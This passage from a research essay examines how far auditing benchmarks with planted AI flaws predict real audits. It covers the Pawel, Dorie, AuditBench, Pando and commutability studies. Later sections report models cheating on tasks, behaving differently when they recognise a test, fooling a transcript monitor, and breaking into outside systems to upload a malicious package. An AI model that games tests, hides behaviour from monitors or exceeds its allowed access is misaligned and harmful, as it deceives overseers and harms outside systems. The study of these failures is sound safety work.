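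Picking the highest-scoring of many versions inflates the reported score, even if all the versions are equally good. Suppose that chance features of the test data move each version's score up or down with a standard deviation of 2 points. The best of 20 versions will then score 3.7 points too high on average, and the best of 100 will score 5 points too high. These figures assume that the chance effects are independent across versions, but versions of one method usually make similar mistakes, so the real inflation would be smaller.

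In a simulation, the tester can remove this inflation by generating new data for the final comparison. But Affycomp had a fixed set of chips, and the earlier Latin-square experiment had fewer than 20 added RNAs. A developer could score much better by finding a setting that suited a few oddly behaving probes, without realizing that this was the reason.

None of this proves that anyone overfitted a method to Affycomp. Repeating the same kind of experiment with different RNAs would show whether the leading methods still perform best. The Platinum Spike experiment can't serve as that test, because it changed the design as well as the RNAs. Irizarry and colleagues revised some of the scores over time, which reduced the benefit of tuning a method to the old ones, but developers still knew the data and the answers.

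### A method with no advantage

Pawel, Kook and Reeve (2022), in *Pitfalls and Potentials in Simulation Studies*, showed how much researchers can improve a method's apparent performance just by choosing what to simulate and report. They invented AINET, a method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes. It modifies the elastic net, a regression that shrinks its coefficients towards zero to avoid fitting noise. AINET sets how strongly to shrink each coefficient using a random forest's estimate of the variable's importance. The researchers expected no benefit from this change in their simulations, although it sounds sensible.

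They first wrote down a plan with 128 scenarios and four competing methods and registered it publicly. The study confirmed their expectation. AINET predicted almost exactly as well as the ordinary elastic net and no better than plain logistic regression. Then they set out to make it look superior:

1. They changed the simulated data so that only a few variables mattered and one of them had a curved effect. AINET now did better than logistic regression when there were few events, such as deaths, for each variable in the model.
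2. They dropped the ordinary elastic net from the comparison, because AINET was still hardly better. They could justify this by pointing out that the three remaining competitors included a simpler method, a more flexible one and one of similar flexibility.
3. They reported only the scenarios with few events per variable. The excuse here is that journals want short papers, and that AINET was meant for data with many variables all along.

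Every number in the final comparison was correct, but a reader would have seen a new method beating three established ones without knowing that a competitor and some scenarios were missing.

Pawel and colleagues list other ways to get the same result. A researcher can tune the new method carefully and leave its competitors at their default settings, switch to a different measure of performance, or keep adding repetitions until a difference appears. If the simulation is slow and has few repetitions, even the starting number of the random number generator can determine which method performs best. Pawel and colleagues stress that researchers who do these things rarely have bad intentions. Trying out different conditions is a normal way to learn how a method works, but it becomes misleading when researchers report only the favourable ones.

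### Protocols, blinding and neutral comparisons

A written protocol fixes the scenarios, competitors and scores in advance. Researchers can still change them, as long as they date each change and give the reason. Peer review can't replace the protocol, because a reviewer may notice that an obvious competitor is missing but can't know that the researchers originally planned to use a different score.

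Protocols are less binding for simulations than for clinical trials because simulations are easy to repeat. A researcher can run one until the result looks good and register the protocol afterwards. Pawel and colleagues admit this and say that nobody knows whether protocols work as well for simulations as they do elsewhere. They still recommend protocols because having one makes the process more transparent.

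Blinding is harder to get around. Researchers can shuffle the names of the methods and reveal them only after settling how to analyse the results. Or one group can generate the data and another can analyse them without knowing the answer.

People with no stake in any of the methods can also run the comparison. Dorie, Hill and colleagues (2017), in *Automated versus do-it-yourself methods for causal inference*, give several reasons to distrust comparisons by a method's inventors. Inventors know their own method better than its rivals, and may run a rival with default settings when it needs careful adjustment. They may report bias but not coverage. Comparisons without a clear winner also tend to stay unpublished. Dorie and colleagues cite Hill's own 2011 paper as an example of one that implemented a rival naively. These are good reasons to expect new methods to do worse when other people test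 them, but Dorie and colleagues only suspect this drop and do not measure it.

### The 2016 causal inference challenge

To get a fairer comparison, Dorie and colleagues held a competition at the 2016 Atlantic Causal Inference Conference. They built the test but were not allowed to enter, and other researchers supplied the methods.

The carrier was a set of 4,802 records with 58 covariates from a large study of pregnant women and their children. Randomly drawn formulas generated the treatments and outcomes. The organisers created 77 scenarios with 100 data sets each, varying features such as how curved the relationships were, how many people received treatment and how much the effect differed between people. Entrants knew which features would vary but not the formulas. They could analyse 20 data sets themselves or submit a program for the organisers to run on all 7,700. There was no public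 leaderboard and no second attempt, so nobody could adjust an entry to the scores.

The organisers compared 30 methods, and the most accurate all used flexible models of the outcome. These included BART, which adds up the predictions of many small decision trees, and TMLE with a super learner. But their 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect only about 82% of the time for BART and 83% for TMLE.

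After presenting the first results, the organisers reopened the competition. The super-learner team added BART to its algorithms, and the organisers built nine more methods by modifying and combining the best entries. With one exception, these late methods were particularly accurate, which Dorie and colleagues call unsurprising. Coverage also improved, to about 92% for the super-learner team's new version and nearly 95% for a combination of BART and TMLE.

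The makers of the late methods had the advantage of knowing what had worked, and the organisers scored their methods on the same 7,700 data sets. With so many data sets, luck can't explain much of the improvement, but the new methods may suit this family of formulas better than they suit others. At least some of the changes seem to have been real improvements. *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative* (2026) notes that some, such as running an algorithm several times from different starting points, have since become recognised good practice.

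A neutral organiser still has to choose the scenarios. Dorie and colleagues dropped 139 of 216 possible combinations of features as trivial or redundant, including simple linear models, because they were more interested in cases where the simplest methods fail. This makes the success of flexible methods less surprising. Curth and colleagues examined some of the challenge's scenarios and found that they also systematically favoured certain algorithms. The competition kept inventors from grading their own methods, but its ranking still depends on the formulas.

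Blinding also weakens as material about a benchmark becomes public. *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative* used the challenge to test ChatGPT Codex 5.2, an AI system that writes and runs code. It argues that the system is unlikely to have learned the answers during training, partly because the entrants' code never became public. But Dorie and colleagues published the code that generates and scores the data, along with a paper explaining which kinds of method won. A language model could have been trained on both. The risk is lower than for a competition whose winning entries are online, but human entrants in 2016 had no such help.

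### The development models in AuditBench

AuditBench has a similar weak point. Sheshadri and colleagues tuned the settings of its auditing tools on 12 of the 56 models. These 12 cover six of the 14 behaviours, each planted in both ways, and all were trained to conceal the behaviour with rewritten confessions but not KTO. To save time, the researchers had a language model judge whether a tool's output pointed to the planted behaviour, rather than running the full agent for each setting. They then kept the setting that did best. For the logit lens, for example, they tried 15 values of a threshold that filters out uninformative words.

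The headline success rates appear to include the 12 models. Sheshadri and colleagues do not mention leaving them out, and for two of the six behaviours they report results from 64 runs each, or 16 on each of the four models with that behaviour.

Tuning can't explain the main result. The 12 models make up 21% of the collection, so if tuning had raised a tool's success on them by 10 percentage points, its overall rate would have risen by about 2 points. The best tool beat ordinary conversation by 22.5 points. For tuning alone to produce that lead, it would have to raise the tool's success on the 12 models by 105 points, which is impossible. In addition, the settings the researchers describe searching over belong to white-box tools, which did worse than the best black-box tools.

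A smaller result is less secure because it could reflect tuning to the development models. On average, white-box tools helped only on the models trained on documents and then on rewritten confessions, and six of the 14 models in that group were development models. The tools did harm in the two groups trained with KTO, which contained no development models. Sheshadri and colleagues attribute the difference to the training. They may well be right, because the tools also failed to help on the transcript models with rewritten confessions, where six of the 14 were development models too. Readers can check this without new experiments by comparing the six development behaviours with the other eight, since the paper gives the results for every model.

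A benchmark's training process can also put a method at a disadvantage. The confessions for AuditBench's concealment training came from a version of Claude instructed to act as PRISM-4 with the planted behaviour. An automated interrogator questioned it with and without prefilling, using a list of openings that worked well. The AuditBench models then learned from rewritten versions of the responses, which prepared them for both kinds of questioning but not for sparse autoencoders or steering. Comparing prefilling with a white-box tool on these models is therefore somewhat unfair to prefilling, though prefilling in bulk still did better than every white-box tool.

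### When the answers are public

Sheshadri and colleagues released the models, the training data and the agent so that others could build better tools. The release is useful for the same reason Affycomp was, and it has the same drawback. A developer can now tune a tool on all 56 models and report its success on the same 56.

An auditor that is a language model may also have learned the benchmark's answers during training. AuditBench's models call themselves PRISM-4, and the paper lists all 14 behaviours. A future investigator agent trained on the paper could recognise the name and guess ten of the 14. It would succeed on 71% of the models without investigating anything, compared with 58.0% for the best tool. The published results do not have this problem, because the agent's underlying model predates the paper. Later results might, and the success rate alone would not reveal it.

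In the 2025 auditing game, Marks and colleagues tried some techniques after the blind teams had finished. Like the late entries in the causal inference challenge, these tests were not blind, because the researchers already knew the answer. Anyone who develops a tool on that model today also knows the answer, having read that the model adds chocolate to recipes.

An AI agent's memory can be cleared between audits, so organisers could copy the format of the 2016 challenge. Developers would submit a finished tool, and the organisers would run it once on models that no outsider had seen, with new behaviours and a new name in place of PRISM-4. The organisers would also have to vary how they plant the behaviours, because keeping the models secret would not remove the advantage that text completion has on models trained on documents.

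### Automated search against planted rules

Tuning used to take a developer's time, which limited how many versions anyone tried. Zhong and colleagues instead asked Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming agent, to improve the auditor in Pando. It tried 78 variants in about 25 hours, for roughly $600. People managed the process and offered general encouragement but made no suggestions about methods.

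During the search, the agent could test its variants only on the car-buying models that had no training in explanations. Zhong and colleagues used the other models to check whether the improvements carried over. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions, with margins of error of about two to four percentage points.

| Models | Gradients | Relevance patching | Best variant from the search |
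|---|---|---|---|
| Car buying, used for the search | 76.8 | 80.7 | 82.7 |
| Other decisions | 78.4 | 79.2 | 80.6 |
| Misleading explanations | 77.6 | 78.7 | 79.5 |

The best variant beat relevance patching by 2.0 points on the car-buying models used for the search, by 1.4 on models that make other decisions and by 0.8 on models with misleading explanations. The variant may have partly adapted to its test cases, or the car-buying models may show larger differences between methods. The lead of relevance patching over plain gradients was also largest on the car-buying models, at 3.9 points compared with 0.8 and 1.1, which fits the second explanation because relevance patching did not come out of this search. All the gains over relevance patching are small compared with the margins of error, so the experiment is weak evidence for either explanation.

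The agent discarded more than 45 attempts, including several with sparse autoencoders, and found no new source of information inside the models. Its improvements came from combining existing tools and presenting their output better. A more capable agent might find more, including peculiarities of the planted rules. The search program from section 5 already benefits from knowing the form of the rules in advance.

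Microarray developers took more than two years to submit some 50 methods to Affycomp, and this agent tried 78 variants in about a day. At that speed, a fixed set of planted models soon stops being a fair test. Zhong and colleagues limited this problem by keeping most of their models out of the search, but they checked those held-out models after each improvement. If a developer uses such checks to decide which variant to keep, the held-out models become part of the tuning, and the final score has to come from models that played no part in any decision.

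## What a good benchmark result says about an untested model

Suppose a developer avoids all the mistakes described so far. The auditing tool finds every planted objective in a set of models that nobody used for tuning, and it rarely raises an alarm on models without one. A company then runs the tool on its own new model and finds nothing. How much this should reassure the company depends on whether the tool works as well on that model as on the benchmark models, and the benchmark doesn't measure that.

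### Refuting a claim and certifying a method

Karim argues that a plasmode can refute a general claim about a method but cannot prove one. A typical claim is that a method's 95% intervals contain the true effect 95% of the time in any large cohort where every patient could have received either treatment. If the intervals contain the true effect only 80% of the time in a simulated cohort of this kind, the claim is false. The simulated patients don't have to resemble real ones, because the claim covers artificial cohorts too. The tester only has to rule out chance, and with 1,000 data sets the standard error of the 80% figure is about 1.3 percentage points.

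If the intervals do contain the truth 95% of the time, the claim holds for that one cohort. Extending it to real patients takes a further premise. Karim distinguishes three things that may or may not carry over from the simulation:

- the target, meaning that the methods estimate the same quantity in both cases
- the difficulty, meaning that each method makes errors of about the same size in both cases
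- the ranking, meaning that the methods come out in the same order

A benchmark that closely matches the difficulty of real audits is guaranteed to rank two methods correctly only if their error rates differ by enough. Suppose two auditing tools miss 30% and 40% of real flaws. A benchmark that gets both rates right to within less than 5 points, half the gap, will put the tools in the right order. If they miss 30% and 31%, the benchmark has to be accurate to within less than half a point to guarantee the right order.

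Benchmark data describe only the benchmark, so they cannot show that its difficulty carries over to an untested model. We could instead assume something else, for instance that the test is at least as hard for the method as any real case, but that assumption would also have to come from outside the benchmark data. Karim knows of no way to check from data whether the difficulty carries over to a particular population, and calls this the one open problem.

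A failure refutes only claims that cover the test case. TMLE's poor coverage in section 2, where the simulation reused the patients' real treatments, doesn't contradict the theory behind the method, because the theory's guarantees require overlap. Its good coverage with regenerated treatments also doesn't show that it would work on the real catheter patients.

The argument applies to audits. Suppose a vendor claims that its tool finds any objective that shows in at least half of the relevant conversations. A tester plants one that shows in 90% of them, and the tool misses it in all 16 runs. The claim is false, and the vendor cannot defend it by objecting that the planted model is unrealistic. The vendor can narrow the claim, perhaps to objectives that arise in reinforcement learning, or blame the agent that used the tool, but buyers learn something either way.

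However, few people make such sweeping claims about auditing tools. A vendor is more likely to say that a tool finds 80% of hidden objectives in commercial models. Missing a planted objective doesn't refute that, because the claim allows for misses and the planted model isn't a commercial one. To use the miss as evidence against the claim, the tester has to assume that real objectives are no easier for the tool to find. Using failures to challenge a claim about averages therefore also requires an assumption about how planted objectives resemble real ones, but it is often easier to defend than the assumption needed to generalize from successes.

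### What many varied successes add

Successes can still make a claim more probable without proving it. How much they add depends on what else could explain them.

A tool might get good results because it finds hidden objectives however they arose, or because it only detects the traces of narrow fine-tuning described in section 7. If both explanations imply a 90% success rate on narrowly fine-tuned models, even fifty successes on such models are no evidence for one over the other. Suppose that on models that acquired their objective during ordinary post-training, the first explanation implies a 90% success rate and the second 20%. Each success on those models then multiplies the odds in favour of the first explanation by 4.5. After three successes, someone who initially thought the two equally likely should be about 99% confident in the first.

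These figures are invented, and they treat the three successes as independent. But they show why testing a few models built in a new way can be more informative than testing many built in the old way. Given what Szablewski and colleagues found, a tester should vary the behaviour, the base model and the training method. Even then, the successes are evidence only against explanations that somebody thought of and tested. For example, a tool might work only on small models, and testing more small models would not reveal this.

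### Controls that behave like real samples

Laboratory medicine has a practical test for whether a control is commutable, meaning that it behaves like a real sample (section 3). A control can fail even if its stated contents are correct, because the processing that keeps it stable may change how an instrument reads it.

For the test, a laboratory measures real samples and the control material with two different procedures. Suppose procedure B reads 5% higher than procedure A on patients' blood. The control is commutable for this pair of procedures if B also reads about 5% higher on it, but not if B reads 20% higher. In the second case, using the control to bring B into line with A would make B's results for patients about 12% lower than A's, a larger gap than the original 5%.

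Linsinger, Auclair and Deprez (2025), in *Commutability study on three CRMs evaluating their suitability for calibration*, tested three freeze-dried blood materials with certified amounts of metals such as lead and mercury. The manufacturer had broken up the blood cells, added calcium, and added the metals to reach high concentrations. The certified values came mostly from laboratories that dissolve blood in acid before measuring it, whereas hospital laboratories usually just dilute it. The researchers therefore compared acid digestion with two dilution methods on 42 clinical samples and six samples of each material.

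They set a limit in advance on how much the difference between two methods on a material could deviate from the difference on clinical samples. A material passed if the whole confidence interval lay within the limit and failed if it lay entirely outside. Of the 22 combinations of metal, material and method they could assess, five passed, one failed and 16 were inconclusive. They would have needed about 20 samples of each material instead of six for most metals, and more than 80,000 for lead in one material.

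Linsinger and colleagues then relaxed the limit and declared the materials suitable, because they calculated that the measurements would still be accurate enough for their purpose despite the extra uncertainty. That is a reasonable defence, but it means the verdict depends on how much error the user can tolerate.

Whether a control passes also depends on the instrument and the statistical rule. According to *Commutability of external quality assessment materials for point‐of‐care glucose testing*, commercial controls failed or were inconclusive on all five glucose meters tested, while homemade whole-blood controls passed on three or four of the five. In *Commutability assessment of new standard reference materials (SRMs)*, one vitamin D material failed for 12 assays under one rule and for five under another. The more lenient rule accepts any control that falls within the scatter of the clinical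 samples. Linsinger and colleagues point out that almost any control passes such a rule if the scatter is large enough.

### Mirror-image DNA

A control added to a patient's sample should behave like human DNA, but the laboratory must be able to tell the two apart. In *Chiral DNA sequences as commutable controls for clinical genomics*, Deveson, Madala and colleagues (2019) met both requirements by reversing human sequences, so that ATGCATGC becomes CGTACGTA. The reversed sequence has the same proportion of each letter and the same repeats, which cause many sequencing errors. Yet software can almost always tell the reversed and normal sequences apart. It placed only 133 of 732 million simulated reads from a reversed human genome on the normal one.

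The researchers made reversed copies of 87 known genetic variants and sequenced them together with DNA from the person who carries the originals. The software found 85 of the 87 variants in both the human DNA and the reversed DNA, and it missed the same two each time. If the misses had been unrelated, the chance of both matching would have been 1 in 3,741. The software's confidence in a variant also agreed slightly better between the human and reversed versions than between two sequencing runs of the same human DNA.

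Deveson and colleagues then added reversed cancer mutations to tumour samples from three lung cancer patients. For each sample, they chose the confidence threshold that removed every false mutation among the controls while keeping as many true ones as possible. In the patients' own DNA, these thresholds left 16 mutations, and much deeper sequencing confirmed 12 of them. The standard threshold left 49, including the same 12. The sample was small, and, as with many spike-ins, the controls did not test the extraction step. But the variant experiment compares each control with its natural counterpart, and tests with planted AI flaws lack that kind of evidence.

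### A commutability test for audits

Auditors could run a similar test with two tools in place of the two measurement procedures, and models with natural flaws, such as those that develop from reward hacking, in place of the clinical samples. The numbers in this example are invented:

| Models | Success with tool A | Success with tool B | Difference (B − A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural flaws | 40% | 50% | +10 points |
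| Planted with invented documents | 85% | 45% | −40 points |
| Planted during ordinary post-training | 30% | 38% | +8 points |

The two tools rank in the opposite order on flaws planted with documents from their order on natural flaws, so models with those planted flaws would be a bad basis for choosing a tool. Flaws planted during post-training preserve the order and would be suitable, although both tools do worse on them than on natural flaws. Commutability therefore supports comparing the two tools, but tool B's 38% would still be a poor estimate of the share of natural flaws it finds. Differences between percentages also shrink near 0% and 100%, so the groups should be of roughly similar difficulty.

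Nobody seems to have run this test, but AuditBench already shows that not all of its models can pass it. On average, white-box tools helped the agent on the models that were easiest to audit and hindered it on those trained with KTO. The tools' effect on natural flaws cannot match both of these results.

The main obstacle is the supply of natural flaws. A hospital laboratory only compares two readings of a patient's blood, so it doesn't need to know how much lead the blood contains. With an auditing tool, somebody has to know whether the tool's guess is right. If researchers discovered the natural flaws with tool A, the collection will contain flaws that tool A can find, and the comparison will favour it. The collection will not include flaws that every existing tool misses.

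The test would also need many runs. With 16 runs per tool and success rates near 50%, the difference between two tools on one planted model has a margin of error of about 35 percentage points. Around 200 runs per tool would reduce it to 10 points. With fewer runs, most verdicts would probably be inconclusive, as they were for the metals in blood.

### How many flaws are enough

Even if the planted flaws were perfect stand-ins for real ones, there would have to be enough of them. Suppose a tool finds all 14 of a benchmark's behaviours. If it really misses a share p of such behaviours, the chance of finding 14 in a row is

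(1 − p)¹⁴

A tool that misses about 19% of behaviours has a 5% chance of a perfect score on 14 independent ones. A perfect score is therefore compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a miss rate as high as 19%. A single miss would raise that limit to about 30%. To show that the miss rate is below 5%, testers need 59 behaviours without a miss, and to show that it is below 1%, they need 299.

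AuditBench has 56 models, but they come in groups of four with the same behaviour. If a tool finds a behaviour in one of the four, it will probably find it in the others too, so the second, third and fourth models add less information than the first. Statisticians allow for this by calculating how many independent cases the sample is worth:

effective number = number of models ÷ (1 + (group size − 1) × r)

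Here r is the correlation between results for models in the same group. With a correlation of 0.7, the 56 models count as about 18 independent models (56 ÷ 3.1). The table shows roughly what a perfect score would mean at several correlations.

| Correlation within groups | Effective number of models | Highest plausible miss rate if the tool finds all 56 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56 | 5% |
| 0.3 | 29 | 10% |
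| 0.7 | 18 | 15% |
| 1 | 14 | 19% |

The 0.7 is an assumption. The true figure may differ from tool to tool, and it must be below 1 for many of them, because the training recipe strongly affected how often the agent succeeded.

The same problem affects the best tool's 58.0% success rate on AuditBench. Treating its 896 runs as independent gives a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. If the models count as only 18 independent models, and the agent either always or never succeeds on a given model, the margin is about 23 points. The right margin for predicting success on new behaviours is somewhere between these two. Comparisons between tools are more precise because all the tools were tested on the same models.

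These calculations also assume that the behaviours are a random sample of the ones an auditor cares about. Sheshadri and colleagues chose theirs, so the limits apply to behaviours of the kind they would choose. Adding more behaviours of the same kind narrows the margin of error but doesn't make the sample more representative.

### Models that recognise a test

Unlike blood or share prices, a language model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, which could make it look safer than it is in ordinary use.

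Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) distinguishes two sources of a model's suspicion that it is being tested. Some clues come from the environment, such as implausible users or inconsistent responses from simulated software, and better simulations can remove them. Others come from the task. A scenario that offers a model secret information and a chance to misuse it looks like a test, but without those elements it would no longer measure the behaviour. Rewriting the scenarios and having a classifier reject unrealistic steps reduced signs of suspicion in Claude models by a median of 47.3%. The developers relied on what the models wrote about being tested, and they have no firm evidence about suspicions the models did not write down. The changes also made opportunities for misbehaviour less conspicuous, and some models no longer noticed them.

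*Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) uses a measure of realism that doesn't depend on what the audited model writes. A second language model sees one transcript from an audit and one from real use, and tries to pick out the audit. The realism win rate is the share of pairs it gets wrong, so an audit that looked exactly like real use would score about 50%. In audits for cheating on programming tasks, Petri's rate was 4.6%. It rose to 32.8% when the researchers gave Petri real system prompts, tool definitions and code to build its scenarios from.

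This is a large improvement, but the judge still recognised the audit in about two thirds of the pairs. The audited model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, cheated about as often in the more realistic audits as in the others. Realism may not matter much for this behaviour, or the audits may still not be realistic enough. Kissane and colleagues suggest that a model might change its behaviour only when it is almost certain which situation it is in.

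More serious scenarios were harder to disguise. When the audited model could prevent its own shutdown, using real prompts and tools left the win rate near zero, and also rewriting the scenario raised it to 19.3%. The judge also tended to mistake real conversations for tests when they contained harmful requests. An unrealistic audit therefore isn't always misleading, because a model that suspects a test both in the audit and in real conversations like these can't use that suspicion to behave well only in the audit.

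Some direct evidence suggests that newer models react to being told about a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began by saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The previous version, Fable 5.1, cheated in 57% of runs without that statement and 53% with it. This was a few days' work on a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

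*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, tracked the properties that allow a monitor to catch an AI agent doing something undesirable, and found that many of them are weakening, some faster than expected. A Chinese news article about the study, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), adds that models sometimes behaved differently when they were being monitored. A tool's success rate on last year's models may therefore overstate how well it works on this year's.

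Benchmarks with planted flaws are poorly suited to testing whether an audit can catch a model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test. To check that the planting worked, testers run the model through test scenarios and keep it if the flaw appears. They would discard a model that hid its flaw in those scenarios, or train it further, so nearly all the flaws that remain are ones that show up in tests. To include the other kind, testers would have to plant a flaw that appears only when the context looks like real use, and check for it both with and without that context.

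### Checking old audits against flaws found later

Companies can also wait for real flaws to come to light and then check whether their earlier audits had found them. Such flaws would serve as a benchmark, as LaLonde's training programme does in econometrics, with the answer coming from events instead of a tester.

Four incidents at Anthropic provide a first opportunity. During cybersecurity exercises, Claude models broke into real outside systems. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 outside systems installed it. In an assessment published in September 2026, Anthropic concluded that the models had explained away evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

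The audits before release had not warned of misalignment this severe. Anthropic had never run a test that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution, but its earlier reports had described milder forms of both faults. Whether the audits missed the flaw or only underestimated it depends on the scoring rule, and anyone who writes the rule afterwards already knows that the model had the flaw. A fairer check would be to give people old audit reports, including some on models without the flaw, and ask which reports contain a warning, without telling them which models had the flaw. That would also produce a false-alarm rate.

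Anthropic also tested its monitoring systems on three of the incidents. One monitor, which reviews transcripts after the fact, flagged about half of Claude Opus 4.7's actions during its attack but only about 1% of Mythos 5's. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor had treated this as true. When Anthropic removed the written reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50% of the same actions. Few people would have thought to plant a flaw that affects a monitor this way. Newer monitors, designed to block escapes from a test environment, caught the behaviour reliably, but this result is weaker evidence because their designers knew what kind of failure to look for.

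A handful of real cases can establish little, as the search for further incidents shows. The first scan, of roughly 141,000 transcripts, missed a group of transcripts with internet access that included one of the four incidents. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, found all four again and found nothing else as serious. By the formula used for 14 behaviours, a search that finds four out of four could still miss up to 53% of such incidents.

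Models may also recognize a simulation meant to recreate a real flaw, and this can make them behave worse rather than better. In Anthropic's simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% and 33% for two newer models. In all the harmful runs that Anthropic reviewed, the models correctly treated some part of the situation as fake. Anthropic thinks this belief makes harmful actions more likely, so the simulation may make the models look worse than they would be on the real internet. But the belief may also have been partly an excuse. When Anthropic replayed the original incident with added hints that the systems were real, Mythos 5 went ahead about as often as before. It gave up its original route only after an explicit statement that it was on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of the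 replays.

Checks of this kind don't depend on whether planted flaws resemble real ones, but they are biased because a missed flaw can be counted only after someone discovers it. Conspicuous flaws, such as a break-in that leaves records on another company's servers, will be overrepresented, and quiet ones may never be counted. Each case also loses much of its value as a test once developers know about it. Anthropic has already added exercises modelled on these incidents to its standard audits, so any future model that passes them will have been built by developers who had those tests in mind.
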